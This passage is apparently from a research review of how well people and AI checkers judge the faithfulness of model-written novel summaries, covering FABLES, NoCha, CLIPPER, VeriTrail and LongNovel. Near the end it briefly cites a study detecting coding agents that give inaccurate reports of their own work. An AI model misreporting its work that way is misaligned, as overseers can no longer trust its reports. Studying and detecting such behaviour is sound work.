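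No group caught all 60 unfaithful summaries. Two were noticed only by the freelancers who worked sentence by sentence, four only by the researchers, and six only by the group with GPT-4's suggestions.

Where the annotators were recruited also mattered. In a trial run, workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk accepted 97% of the summaries, freelancers on Upwork accepted 64%, and the researchers accepted 45%. Kim and colleagues also recruited on Upwork. Their readers had to label each claim separately and look for quotations, which should have helped them catch more errors, but they were working from novels, while the trial used stories less than a page long. They very likely missed some errors, so the 7.9% of claims they labelled unfaithful is more likely too low than too high.

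### Why readers disagree

When two readers label a claim differently, one of them may have made a mistake. For example, in a *STORYSUMM* summary, Jane forces Margot to throw some AirTags out of a car window, but in the story Jane throws them herself. A reader who missed this would presumably change their label after seeing the passage.

Showing readers the passage doesn't help when they interpret it differently, as they might when judging the claim that Forest, in *Divine Rivals*, is torn over his past.

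Readers can also agree about the story but disagree about what a claim in the summary means. Suppose a summary says that Anna "abandons" her father's trade. One reader accepts this because she sold the press. Another objects that she finds work with a printer in Amsterdam. A more precise claim would resolve the disagreement.

Kim and colleagues don't report which of these reasons lay behind their ten disagreements. With a novel it can be hard to tell, because one of the readers may have forgotten the relevant chapter. The reasons are easier to study with short stories. The *STORYSUMM* stories average 767 words, about three minutes' reading, so everyone can read the whole text just before judging a summary. Readers may still miss something through inattention.

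In *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025), Subbiah, Kim and colleagues used these stories to study interpretation and wording. All three annotators agreed on 73% of the claims in the models' summaries. Graduate students also summarised 15 of the stories for the study without AI help, and all three annotators agreed on 76% of the claims in those summaries. The difference could be due to chance. So the ambiguity isn't unique to language models, and better models may not remove it.

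These figures are much lower than the 91.3% in FABLES, partly because they require three people to agree rather than two. When three people split over a yes-or-no label, one of the three pairs still agrees, so 73% agreement among all three means about 82% for an average pair. That is still lower than in FABLES, perhaps because amateurs wrote the stories and left some things unclear by accident.

The 82% is also hard to reconcile with the kappa of 0.85 for sentences from the same summaries. Kappa can never be higher than the raw agreement between pairs, so the two studies can't have scored the same labels in the same way. The near-perfect agreement may have depended on the particular group of freelancers or on how the researchers counted.

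Two of the researchers sorted the ambiguous claims into four types:

- The claim uses a word or phrase that overlaps in meaning with the story but can be read in other ways.
- It assumes a minor detail that the story doesn't state.
- It skips an important step in how one event caused another.
- It makes explicit something that the story only implies. One summary reports an alien abduction, for instance, where the story mentions only a "strange figure".

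Loose wording was the most common type, and making something explicit was the rarest. So most of the ambiguity came from the summariser, and comparatively little came from authors who left a question open on purpose.

If wording is the main problem, rewriting the claims should help. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite claims that it found ambiguous or unfaithful, and showed annotators either the original or the new version. All three annotators agreed on 36% of the originals and 57% of the rewrites. The 36% is far below 73% because it covers only claims that the model rewrote. Annotators preferred the rewrites 77% of the time.

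It is less clear how much of the 21-point gain in agreement came from removing ambiguity. A majority of annotators judged only 20% of the originals faithful, compared with 89% of the rewrites, so the model was also correcting plain errors. This change in the mix of labels raises the agreement expected by chance. By a rough calculation, annotators labelling at random, at rates that would produce those majorities, would agree 38% of the time on the originals and 52% on the rewrites. That increase alone could account for about 14 of the 21 points.

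In another, more convincing experiment, Subbiah and colleagues had Claude write ambiguous versions of clear claims and clearer versions of ambiguous ones. All three annotators agreed on 27% of the ambiguous versions and 56% of the clearer ones. Some of the ambiguous versions also contained new errors, but these generally made agreement easier, so they don't explain the gap.

Kim and colleagues could have had a model tidy up their claims in this way before readers saw them. Readers would probably have agreed more often, but they would have been labeling the tidied claims instead of the summary. The summarizing model would have got credit for corrections to its vague or slightly wrong statements.

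### One label for many statements

Another problem is that readers who give a whole summary a single label may not apply a strict definition of faithfulness, under which a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is. *Averaging Bias* tests whether people apply this rule.

The researchers had five openly available models judge every summary sentence in four collections where each summary has one human label. They combined each model's judgements in two ways. The strict score was the lowest sentence score, so a single unfaithful sentence gives the summary a 0. The lenient score was the average, so a summary with one unfaithful sentence out of three gets 0.67. In two of the collections, the human labels correlated better with the lenient score than with the strict score for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

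The models' own mistakes could produce the same result, since one false alarm is enough to ruin a strict score. To check this, the researchers labelled sentences from 100 summaries by hand. They found that, under their mathematical assumptions, the models' error rates were low enough that the strict score would have won if people had followed the strict rule. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had accepted, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

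People may be trying to apply the strict rule but overlooking errors, rather than averaging. This would produce a similar pattern of labels, because the more bad sentences a summary has, the more likely a reader is to notice one. In either case, a summary with a single error tends to get a favourable label.

Labelling each claim separately reduces the problem. A FABLES reader did not have to decide whether two errors in 24 claims were too many, and the researchers could average the labels openly. If each summary had received a single strict label, all but four of the 130 would have failed, and the results would have shown almost no difference between Opus and Mixtral.

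But a claim can itself be a small summary. FABLES claims could run to two sentences, and Kim and colleagues note that some contain several smaller claims. *Averaging Bias* repeats its analysis on about 10,000 sentences that people had labelled one by one. A model split each sentence into about five parts, and the same five models judged the parts. The average again matched the human labels better than the strict score did, for every model and in both collections. The researchers then checked 20 sentences that people had accepted although all five models rejected some part of them. Nine contained a real error, such as the wrong number for a resolution in an otherwise correct sentence.

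The claim that Anna sells her father's printing press after the Great Fire of 1666 to pay her brother's debts has at least four parts. A reader who remembers the sale vividly may accept the whole claim without noticing that the novel moves the fire to 1667. Readers can use the "partial support" label for a claim like this only if they notice the error, and they then have to decide whether a wrong date or motive makes the claim unfaithful or only partly supported. Kim and colleagues considered "partial support" and "can't verify" more subjective than the other two labels, and left those two out when they tested automatic checkers.

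## Readers who write true and false claims

Karpinska and colleagues avoided most of the doubtful cases by having people who had already read a book write true and false claims about it, rather than judge what a model had written. The researchers then tested whether models could tell the true claims from the false ones. Their dataset, NoCha (short for "a novel challenge"), contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Each pair has a true and a false claim about the same point, worded as similarly as possible.

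### An example from *The Tainted Cup*

The sample pair on NoCha's home page is about Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. Nusis, a specialist known as an Apoth, examines a "reagents key" from a wooden chest belonging to a character called Rona. The true claim is that, despite her skills, Nusis can't work out what type of portal the key opens. The false claim is that she uses her skills to work this out. The reader who wrote the pair explained that the "key" is actually the cure for dappleglass poisoning.

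Each pair has one true claim and one false claim. A model gets the full text of the book and one of the claims, explains its reasoning in a paragraph, and answers true or false. It judges the other claim separately and gets credit for the pair only if both answers are right. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right on average. A model that always answered "false" would get half the claims right but none of the pairs.

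One model rejected the true claim about Nusis on the grounds that the key hadn't come from Rona's chest. When it judged the false claim, it didn't dispute that the key came from the chest. If the claims were scored separately, the model would get one out of two even though it contradicted itself.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, labelled 76.7% of individual claims correctly, but got both claims right in only 55.8% of pairs. Going by the counts that Karpinska and colleagues published, it contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both claims in 258 of the 617 pairs it attempted, and got both wrong in only 15. That contradiction rate of about 42% is not much better than the 50% expected from coin flips.

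### Writing and checking the pairs

The 23 writers were 18 freelancers from Upwork and five volunteers, including three of the researchers. They covered 63 new books, several of them also in FABLES, and four classics. The freelancers earned $3 to $5 per pair of claims and wrote six to ten pairs an hour. After the first 10 to 15 pairs for a book, good pairs became much harder to write, so a larger set needs more books.

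Karpinska and colleagues asked the writers for claims that were either indisputably true or indisputably false, with some truth in the false ones. They told the writers that the claims should be "tricky" for a model, and that swapping names at random wouldn't make a claim hard. In one of the false claims, Martha marries Jonathan Strong despite her romantic ties with Patrick. In the book, she marries Jonathan before she gets involved with Patrick.

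For practice, the writers received model-generated false claims and wrote true counterparts. The researchers kept the pairs that passed quality control, and about 30% of the final pairs contain one model-generated claim. Some of those claims came from FABLES.

The whole set cost $3,330, including $285 for second readers and $242 for judgements of how much of the book each pair required. That is about $1.66 per claim, almost the same as the cost of a FABLES label. The total excludes the time of two researchers, who each spent around 160 hours corresponding with writers and reviewing claims. Together they spent 19 minutes per pair, roughly two to three times as long as the writers took. At $18 an hour, their time would have added nearly $5,800.

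To check the labels, the researchers hired second readers for six of the books. These readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels (97.4%), and all four disagreements came from two pairs of claims. In one pair, the second reader thought a couple had been engaged for three years, but they had been together for three and engaged for two. In the other, about *The Great Gatsby*, the original writer had confused the book with a film of it.

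Agreement was higher than the 91.3% in FABLES, and more impressive, because half the claims are false and so chance agreement is only about 50%. But these readers weren't necessarily more careful, because they judged only statements that someone had chosen for having a clear answer, whereas FABLES readers had to label whatever the summariser wrote.

Four readers also judged how much text someone would need to check each of 121 pairs. They decided that 12.4% of these pairs required a sentence or two, 39.7% a single longer passage and 47.9% the whole book. The label "whole book" is slightly misleading, because the instructions defined it as evidence scattered through the text, and two distant chapters would be enough. A pair also went into this category if only one of its claims needed scattered evidence. Individually, 38.0% of the true claims and 47.1% of the false ones needed scattered evidence.

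### How the models of 2024 did

GPT-4o scored 55.8%, well ahead of Claude 3 Opus (49.4%) and Gemini Pro 1.5 (48.1%). None of the five open-weight models, which anyone can download, did better than chance. The models didn't all complete the same pairs, because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused to process nearly half the claims. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models completed, the top three stayed in the same order.

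The commercial models did best on pairs that needed only a sentence or two of the book (59.8%) and worst on those that needed the whole book (41.6%). The direction of this gap is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the 59.8% is based on 15 pairs. Genre mattered about as much. The models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, where the rules of the world come from the book itself.

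Karpinska and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge each claim using only excerpts that a keyword-ranking program picked from the book. With five excerpts, it got 25.9% of the whole-book pairs right, about the same as guessing. With 50 excerpts, which made up 17% of the average book, it got 41.4% of the whole-book pairs and 73.3% of the sentence-level pairs right. Keyword search also seems to have made the model too likely to reject claims. With five excerpts, it correctly rejected 90% of the false claims in the full set but accepted only a third of the true ones, presumably because the excerpts didn't include the evidence for them.

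Extra text could also lower accuracy. For four short-story collections, the researchers tested models on the same claims with either the relevant story or the entire collection. Opus's accuracy fell by as much as 44.5 percentage points with the entire collection, while the Gemini models' accuracy stayed fairly stable.

GPT-4o sometimes labeled a claim correctly but explained it wrongly, so a correct label didn't show that it had understood the book. Three of the researchers read the explanations for seven books they knew, and found errors in 15 of the 69 that GPT-4o gave for correct labels. For example, it correctly labeled as false a claim that Grace, in *Safe and Sound*, calls Levi to help dispose of a body, but part of the passage it quoted as evidence doesn't appear in the novel.

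### Scores since 2024

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) gives the top score on NoCha as 67.4%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September 2024. This appears to be the most recent top score in a published paper. It is clearly better than GPT-4o's score but far below the second readers' 97%, and we can't tell from it how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

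More recently, Yu and colleagues wrote in *PRELUDE* that models have "largely conquered" the public sample. But Karpinska and colleagues released only the pairs about the four classics: *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables*, *The Great Gatsby* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. They kept the rest private because those books are under copyright and because publishing the claims would let developers train on them.

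In Yu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o labelled 80.2% of the claims correctly with no text and only 73.8% when given passages from the book, which suggests that models do well on the public sample because they remember the books. These percentages are for single claims, where chance is 50%. If GPT-4o labelled 80.2% of claims correctly, it could have labelled both claims correctly in anywhere from about 60% to 80% of pairs, so "conquered" is also somewhat overstated.

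Other systems have scored poorly even on the public sample. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available Qwen models that received three to ten excerpts, sometimes with a summary of the book. An ordinary 72-billion-parameter model with excerpts got at most 41.3% of the pairs right.

| System | What it had to go on | Test | Score | Chance |
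|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole book | NoCha, pairs | 55.8% | 25% |
| o1-preview | Whole book | NoCha, pairs | 67.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Memory only | Public sample, single claims | 80.2% | 50% |
| Best system tested by Li and colleagues | Summary and excerpts | Public sample, pairs | 55.6% | 25% |

A high score on four classics therefore doesn't show that a model could do as well on a novel it had never seen. The private set was a better test of this in 2024, but Yu and colleagues point out that newer models inevitably become familiar with its books as training data grows. The NoCha team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models* page, but those books came out long before current models' training cutoffs.

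Testing a model without the text, as Yu and colleagues did, can reveal contamination but can't rule it out. Karpinska and colleagues note that a model that fails such a test may still benefit, when given the text, from having been trained on the book. They consider new books the safest option.

### Pairs written by machine

Pham and colleagues tried doing without readers because they wanted thousands of claim pairs for training models, and readers would have been too expensive. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write claims from a whole book, only 26.9% of the 52 claims they checked were free of errors. Some claims were invalid, many came with explanations that pointed to the wrong chapter, and others repeated each other.

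CLIPPER instead shortens the book before writing the claims:

1. Claude outlines each chapter, listing its characters and five to seven main events. GPT-4o writes a short summary of the whole book.
2. Claude picks two or three events from the outlines, either from one chapter or from several, and writes a true claim, a false counterpart and the reasoning for each.
3. Claude removes duplicates, and GPT-4o checks the claims against the outlines.

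The outlines are about a tenth as long as the books. Pham and colleagues used 479 public-domain books and ended up with about 19,000 claims at $0.05 each, about $950 in total. At NoCha's rate, readers would have charged more than $31,000. In a check of 66 claims, 83.3% had no errors, but 9.1% were still invalid. GPT-4o had compared the claims only with the outlines, so it couldn't catch a mistake already in an outline.

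Training on these claims raised the NoCha score of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, from 16.5% to 32.2%, and that of a similar Qwen model from 24.1% to 32.4%. These were the best scores for models under 10 billion parameters at the time, but still not far above chance. On CLIPPER's own test pairs, from books not used in training, the Llama model went from 27.9% to 76.0%.

Pham and colleagues think the gap between 76.0% and 32.2% is probably due to the kind of events in the claims. CLIPPER's claims come from an outline, so they are about events important enough for a model to include. Readers can write claims about anything in the book. An outline of the novel about Anna would mention that she sold the printing press, but it might leave out that the buyer had once been her father's apprentice, and a reader could write a claim about that. Another possible reason is that CLIPPER's training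 and test claims came from the same process, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that process as well as how to check a claim.

CLIPPER and NoCha also differ in their false claims. Many of the false CLIPPER claims that the trained Qwen model labeled true were false because of a changed name, object or place. One claim about a western, for example, put a stolen herd of cattle in Harrison's possession instead of General Pasquale's. NoCha's writers had instructions to avoid such random swaps.

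### Clear labels, but chosen errors

The main advantage of claim pairs is that researchers can reuse them. Adding a model to FABLES means generating 26 new summaries and paying readers $40 per summary to judge them, about $1,040 in all. The readers also have to remember the books. Testing another model on NoCha requires no readers. Running GPT-4o over the whole set cost an estimated $640, and Claude 3 Opus $3,350. The answers are also easy to score, since each claim is either true or false.

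However, NoCha measures whether a model can check a statement about a book, not how faithful its summaries are, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Readers chose errors they thought would be tricky, so the frequencies of those errors don't show what summarisers get wrong. The model-generated claims in about 30% of the pairs narrow this difference a little, but the researchers selected those claims too.

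Requiring indisputable answers also excludes much of what makes summaries hard to judge. FABLES readers labelled 13.2% of claims as only partly supported, and NoCha excludes such claims. A claim pair also cannot show what a summary leaves out.

The proportions are also artificial. Half of NoCha's claims are false, whereas 7.9% of the claims in FABLES are unfaithful. GPT-4o caught 75.9% of the false claims in NoCha but also rejected 22.5% of the true ones. At those rates, if 8 out of 100 summary claims were false, it would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 21 true ones. Claims from ordinary summaries are probably easier to check than those written to trick a model, so this estimate may be too pessimistic. Finding out requires testing automatic checkers on claims that summarisers actually produced.

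## Automatic checkers measured against readers

Kim and colleagues ran such a test on seven of the 26 FABLES books. To limit the cost, they chose books under 125,000 tokens, each with at least one unfaithful claim. The summaries of these books contained 866 claims. Dropping the 143 that readers had labeled partly supported or impossible to verify left 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. This made the test easier than ordinary use, where a checker would also have to handle claims like those 143.

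The model saw one claim at a time and had to say whether it was true or false, going by the context supplied. GPT-4 Turbo did this with four kinds of context:

- nothing at all
- five passages of up to 256 tokens each, which a keyword-ranking program had picked from the book
- the quotations that the readers had given for the claim
- the whole book.

Claude 3 Opus did it only with the whole book.

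### Too little text and too much

A checker that approved every claim would agree with the readers 90.5% of the time and never catch an error. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and Kim and colleagues used F1 instead. For unfaithful claims, it combines two shares:

precision = (unfaithful claims flagged) / (all claims flagged)

recall = (unfaithful claims flagged) / (all unfaithful claims)

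F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect checker has an F1 of 1. A checker that rejected every claim would have 100% recall but only 9.5% precision, for an F1 of 0.174.

| Context | Model | Faithful claims accepted | Unfaithful claims caught | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 19% | 75% | 0.167 |
| Retrieved passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 57% | 0.249 |
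| Readers' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 52% | 83% | 0.259 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 93% | 41% | 0.386 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 95% | 59% | 0.582 |

(The percentages in the first three rows are averages over the seven books.)

With no text, GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse than a checker that rejects everything. This doesn't rule out contamination, because the prompt told the model to go by the context. It mostly answered "false" when there wasn't any, as a model following that instruction might do even if it knew the novel.

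GPT-4 Turbo rejected too many claims when it had short extracts and accepted too many when it had the whole book. With only the readers' quotations, it caught most of the false claims but also rejected about half of the true ones. The quotations came from the right places but often gave too little context. With the whole book, it accepted nearly every claim, including 41 of the 69 false ones. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in NoCha, where it rejected most true claims when it had only five excerpts.

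The quotations did worse than the retrieved passages on faithful claims and about as well on unfaithful ones. Across all 26 books the quotations scored higher, 0.259 to 0.215, although Kim and colleagues write that the quotations did worse. Longer retrieved passages improved the results, but not enough to match the whole book.

### The best checker of 2024

Opus caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims, a recall of 59%. It also wrongly flagged 31 faithful claims, so its precision was 57%. Opus agreed with the readers on 91.8% of all claims, only slightly more than the 90.5% it would have reached by approving every claim.

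Three-quarters of the 28 unfaithful claims that Opus missed needed indirect reasoning, compared with 62.8% of all the unfaithful claims in the seven books. By a rough calculation, Opus caught about half of the claims that needed indirect reasoning and nearly three-quarters of the others. With so few claims, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. Kim and colleagues also found that Opus had particular trouble when a claim was about something other than the story, when Opus judged a claim by common sense, and when it mixed up characters.

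A second model would have been little help. GPT-4 Turbo also missed at least 24 of the 28 claims that Opus missed, so flagging every claim that either model marked as wrong would have caught at most four more errors, while adding many of GPT-4 Turbo's 48 false alarms.

Some of Opus's 31 false alarms may have been real errors that the readers overlooked. Kim and colleagues don't report rechecking them. If 10 were real, Opus's precision would rise to 71% and its recall to 65%.

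The fairest standard for a checker is how closely a second reader agrees with the first. In FABLES, the second readers had a kappa of 0.62 with the original ones. The counts for Opus give a kappa of about 0.54, and those for GPT-4 Turbo about 0.32. On these figures, Opus was not far behind a person. But the second readers also had to label partly supported and unverifiable claims, which Opus never saw, and they would probably have agreed more often on the clear cases alone. Their kappa is also based on only 115 claims.

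### Nearly the price of a reader

Checking claims against the whole book cost about $720 with GPT-4 Turbo and $1,070 with Opus. Opus cost $1.48 per claim, compared with $1.65 for a reader, who also supplied quotations, some reasons, and a comment on what the summary left out.

The cost was high because the researchers sent the whole book again with every claim. The seven books average about 98,000 tokens, so checking 723 claims took about 71 million tokens of input. Putting all the claims from a summary in one prompt would mean sending a book only 35 times, once for each summary, and would cut the input by about 95%. Kim and colleagues didn't try this, so it is unclear whether Opus would have checked a list of 20 claims as carefully as a single one.

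### A correct total and a wrong ranking

Researchers often want to know which of several models summarises most faithfully, and for that they may not need a checker to be right about every claim. Opus looks good for this purpose. It flagged 72 claims as unfaithful and the actual total was 69, so its estimate of the overall error rate was almost exactly right.

The estimates for individual summarisers were much worse. Kim and colleagues published the counts but not the rates in the table below, which were calculated from those counts for this report.

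| Summariser | Claims | Unfaithful according to readers | Flagged by Opus | Flagged by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 141 | 0.7% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | 163 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 16.0% |
| Mixtral | 162 | 11.1% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 124 | 13.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 133 | 16.5% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| All five | 723 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% |

GPT-4 was the second most faithful summariser of these seven books according to the readers, but fourth according to Opus's flags, behind Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo.

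The total came out right because Opus's 28 misses and 31 false alarms nearly cancelled out, but they didn't cancel out for every individual summariser. Opus missed two of GPT-4's errors and raised ten false alarms, which made GPT-4 look worse than it was. It missed eight of Mixtral's errors and raised three false alarms, which made Mixtral look better than it was. Testing the checker only on the pooled claims would not have revealed this.

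GPT-4 Turbo's total was also close, but nearly two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Its ranking was far worse than Opus's. It ranked itself first, although the readers ranked it fourth, and it ranked GPT-4 last. It flagged only three of its own 124 claims and missed 14 of its 17 errors.

That could mean that a model favours its own work, or that it misreads a passage the same way when summarising and checking. Opus doesn't fit either explanation, because the seven claims it flagged from its own summaries were all faithful. GPT-4 Turbo's errors may have been hard to catch, since Opus missed eight of the same 17. In FABLES as a whole, readers rejected an unusually large share of GPT-4 Turbo's unfaithful claims for having no support in the book, and a checker that looks for contradictions won't find any in those claims.

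These numbers are so small that six fewer false alarms would have put GPT-4 back in second place in Opus's ranking. The readers' own ranking is also uncertain in the middle, and it differs from the ranking for all 26 books, in which Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo tied for last. Even so, a checker can get the average right and still mislead someone choosing between summarisers.

### Tracing a claim back to the book

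*VeriTrail*, from Microsoft Research, describes a checker that uses the intermediate summaries from hierarchical merging. The summaries in its FABLES test had four levels: chunks of the book, summaries of the chunks, merged summaries, and the final summary. The checker starts at the top and works down:

1. A model splits the claim into parts. "Anna sells her father's printing press to pay her brother's debts" becomes one statement about the sale and another about the reason for it. The program keeps these parts as context for the later steps.
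2. The program takes the texts that went directly into the final summary and numbers their sentences. A model picks the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any number that doesn't match a real sentence, so the model can't invent a quotation.
3. A model decides whether this evidence fully supports the claim, fails to, or leaves the matter open. If the previous step turned up no sentences, the claim fails.
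4. The program goes down a level. If the claim passed or the matter was open, it looks only at the texts behind the sentences the model picked. If the claim failed, it looks at the texts behind everything it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
5. These steps repeat until the program reaches the book itself, or until the claim has failed a set number of times in a row.

Suppose a merged summary gives the brother's debts as Anna's motive, but the summary of the relevant chunk, like the novel, says she wanted to buy a passage to Amsterdam. The claim passes at the first level and fails at the next two, so the checker reports that it is unsupported and that the error probably arose in the merged summary. None of the checkers in FABLES could locate an error this way, which would help someone trying to fix the summariser.

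### FABLES+ and where its labels come from

FABLES has no record of the intermediate summaries, so the researchers rebuilt part of it as FABLES+, using the 22 books whose text Kim and colleagues shared with them. They kept the original summaries of the chunks and had GPT-3.5 Turbo redo the merging for half the books and GPT-4 for the other half. The new summaries yielded 734 claims.

About 48% of the claims got their labels from FABLES. GPT-4o looked for new claims implied by something the readers had accepted or written, and the researchers kept only the clear matches. For example, FABLES readers had accepted a claim that villagers and a prosecutor blame Altha's powers for John Milburn being trampled to death by his cows, so the new claim that she is accused of his murder counted as faithful.

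The researchers labelled the rest by hand. *VeriTrail* doesn't state whether these annotators had read the novels, and it gives no figure for agreement on their labels. This matters more than the 48% suggests, because claims could inherit only the label "faithful", so all of the roughly 100 "not fully supported" labels came from the new annotation. FABLES+ is good evidence about claims that prior readers accepted, but the people who labelled its errors may have known the books only through searching them.

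The standard is also stricter than in the earlier test by Kim and colleagues, which left out partly supported claims. Here, a claim with any unsupported part counts as unsupported.

### What tracing added

*VeriTrail* reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, out of 100. The table gives the main results for FABLES+. GPT-4o did the checking in the first three rows.

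| Checker | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were right | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing, always down to the book | 84.5 | 70.8% | 75.6% | $1.20 |
| Tracing, stopping at the first failure | 74.0 | 86.5% | 44.1% | $0.90 |
| Retrieval of 15 chunks | 69.6 | 69.8% | 39.6% | $0.12 |
| Whole book, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.1 | 31.2% | 33.7% | $0.38 |
| Whole book, GPT-4.1 Mini | 60.7 | 17.7% | 68.0% | $0.06 |

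Tracing to the book caught almost the same share of unsupported claims as retrieval did, but raised only about 22 false alarms, compared with 102 for retrieval, as estimated from the percentages. Stopping at the first failure caught more errors but raised about 105 false alarms, presumably because a merged summary can omit the evidence for a claim that the book supports.

The best setting has an F1 of about 0.73 on unsupported claims alone. That is well above the 0.58 for Opus in FABLES, but the claims, labels and standard all differ, so the gap doesn't show how much checkers improved.

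The gap of more than 23 points over whole-book checking is also less impressive than it looks, because the comparison used GPT-4.1 Mini, a small, cheap model that accepted nearly every claim. A stronger model given the whole book might have come much closer. *VeriTrail* didn't test Opus, which had the best whole-book score in FABLES, equivalent to a macro F1 of about 77.

The improvement on novels seems to come from having a model pick the evidence, not from tracing itself. The model goes through the text in batches of 40 sentences and picks out what bears on the claim, which is closer to how a careful person would check it than reading the book in one go or searching for keywords. In an experiment on six of the books, the researchers kept the tracing but picked evidence with an ordinary retrieval program instead. The best macro F1 for this version was 61.5, compared with 66.6 for plain retrieval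 and 69.2 for the original method when it stopped at the first failure.

The wording of the prompt mattered less. Kim and colleagues had asked their checkers to answer only "true" or "false", which might have hurt their performance. When the researchers at Microsoft tried that prompt on the same six books, GPT-4.1 Mini's whole-book score rose by about three points and the retrieval scores fell by about one.

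The most accurate setting cost nearly three-quarters as much as a FABLES reader. Cheaper models cost $0.06 to $0.09 a claim when tracing stopped at the first failure, and they still mostly outperformed retrieval. The method also needs a record of the intermediate summaries, and there are none when a model reads a whole novel and writes the summary in one step, as current models can. The checker still works in that case, but only by picking sentences from the book and judging the claim against them.

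### Checkers in 2026

Newer models have replaced all the checkers described so far, and no one appears to have published results for a 2026 model on the FABLES or FABLES+ labels. The scores above therefore can't show what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would miss.

The closest recent test is *LongNovel*, in which a model sees a long stretch of a novel and a whole summary of it, and judges whether the summary contains hallucinations. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries accepted and the share of bad ones caught, so guessing gets 0.50. On texts of about 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 0.83, GPT-5.2 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.67. Asking Sonnet to reason step by step raised its score to 0.75. DeepSeek did no worse on the longest texts than on texts of 16,000 tokens, where it scored 0.79, but Sonnet's score was about nine points lower on the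 longest texts.

Claude 3 Opus scored 0.77 on the same measure in FABLES, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Models inserted many of the errors in *LongNovel* and helped decide which other summaries counted as hallucinated. Two annotators then checked 204 of the 600 test summaries. The results for the longest texts also come from only 100 summaries, so DeepSeek's true score could be between 0.75 and 0.90.

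*LongNovel* also shows a danger of combining many small checks. In one experiment, a program cut each summary into short segments and matched each with a passage from the novel. A summary passed only if every segment passed. GPT-5.2's score rose by a point or two, but the score of DeepSeek-V3, an older model, fell from 0.68 to 0.51 on texts of 64,000 tokens because its mistakes on single segments added up.

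The same would happen with the claims in FABLES. Opus wrongly flagged 4.7% of faithful claims, and the average summary has about 24 claims. If the false alarms were independent, a summary with no errors would get through without a flag only about 31% of the time.

Models also struggle to list every error in a long text. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had a model list the contradictions in machine-written stories. The number it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about as much again at 100,000. They attribute this to the model's inability to list every contradiction in such a long text, so they had it look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, using the earlier text as evidence. Checking a summary claim by claim avoids part of this problem, since the summary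 supplies the list of claims to check.

Finding the right part of the book may still be harder for a model than judging it. *Narrative World Model* (2026) tested question answering on long fiction. A model given every earlier chapter, typically about 80,000 tokens, did no better than one given about a seventh as much text in retrieved passages. It did far better with only the chapters that contained the answer. In FABLES, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo did worse with the readers' quotations than with the whole book. This may be because the quotations were short, averaging 195 tokens, while a chapter includes the surrounding scene. If so, a checker would do best with a few complete scenes, which readers could have pointed to more easily than they found quotations.

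Checkers do better in some other fields. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) tested a checker on the claims that AI programming agents make about their own work. The checker scored an F1 of 0.89 on unfaithful claims, compared with 0.68 for a simpler method. For example, an agent might claim that a web page loads more results as the user scrolls, when the user actually has to press a button. That claim can be checked directly against the code, whereas a claim that two characters in a novel bond over shared experiences may depend on scenes throughout the book.

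Rerunning the FABLES test on a current model would be cheap. Sending each of the 723 claims with the full text of its book, one of seven, would cost about $710 at the $10 per million input tokens that Anthropic listed for Claude Fable 5.1, and the labels are free. The novels are now old enough that they may have been in the model's training data, so the researchers would also need to run the claims without the text and prompt the model to answer from memory. If it caught most of the 69 unfaithful claims that way, a high score with the text would be weak evidence of how well it checks a summary of a new book.

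## What the studies imply for judging long inputs at scale

The FABLES labels are free to reuse, but judging summaries of a new text requires new readers who already know it. Such readers are scarce outside popular fiction, and each one finds fewer errors as summaries improve.

### Texts that few people have read

A popular novel has thousands of readers with no stake in it, but perhaps only the lawyers who drafted a contract have read all of it, and only the people handling a case know the whole file. Each maintainer of a large program may know only part of it. A researcher can't recruit such people on a freelancing site for $18 an hour, and the documents are often confidential.

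People who already know a contract resemble the short-story writers who judged summaries of their own work. A lawyer who remembers what a clause was meant to achieve may accept a summary that its wording doesn't support.

Some non-fiction, such as histories, biographies and major court judgments, also has outside readers. Anyone can check some claims about a program by running it. For most other documents, researchers would have to pay someone to read them. That expense is acceptable if the same reader then judges many summaries of one document. But someone who wants a single summary of a case file gains little from paying a person to read the whole file and check the summary, since that reader could write it instead.

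### How long a book stays recent

Claude Fable 5.1's training data run to June 2026. To test it in December 2026 on books it can't have seen, researchers would need novels published in roughly the past five months and people who had already read them. By contrast, the FABLES books came out over about 13 months, apart from two older titles.

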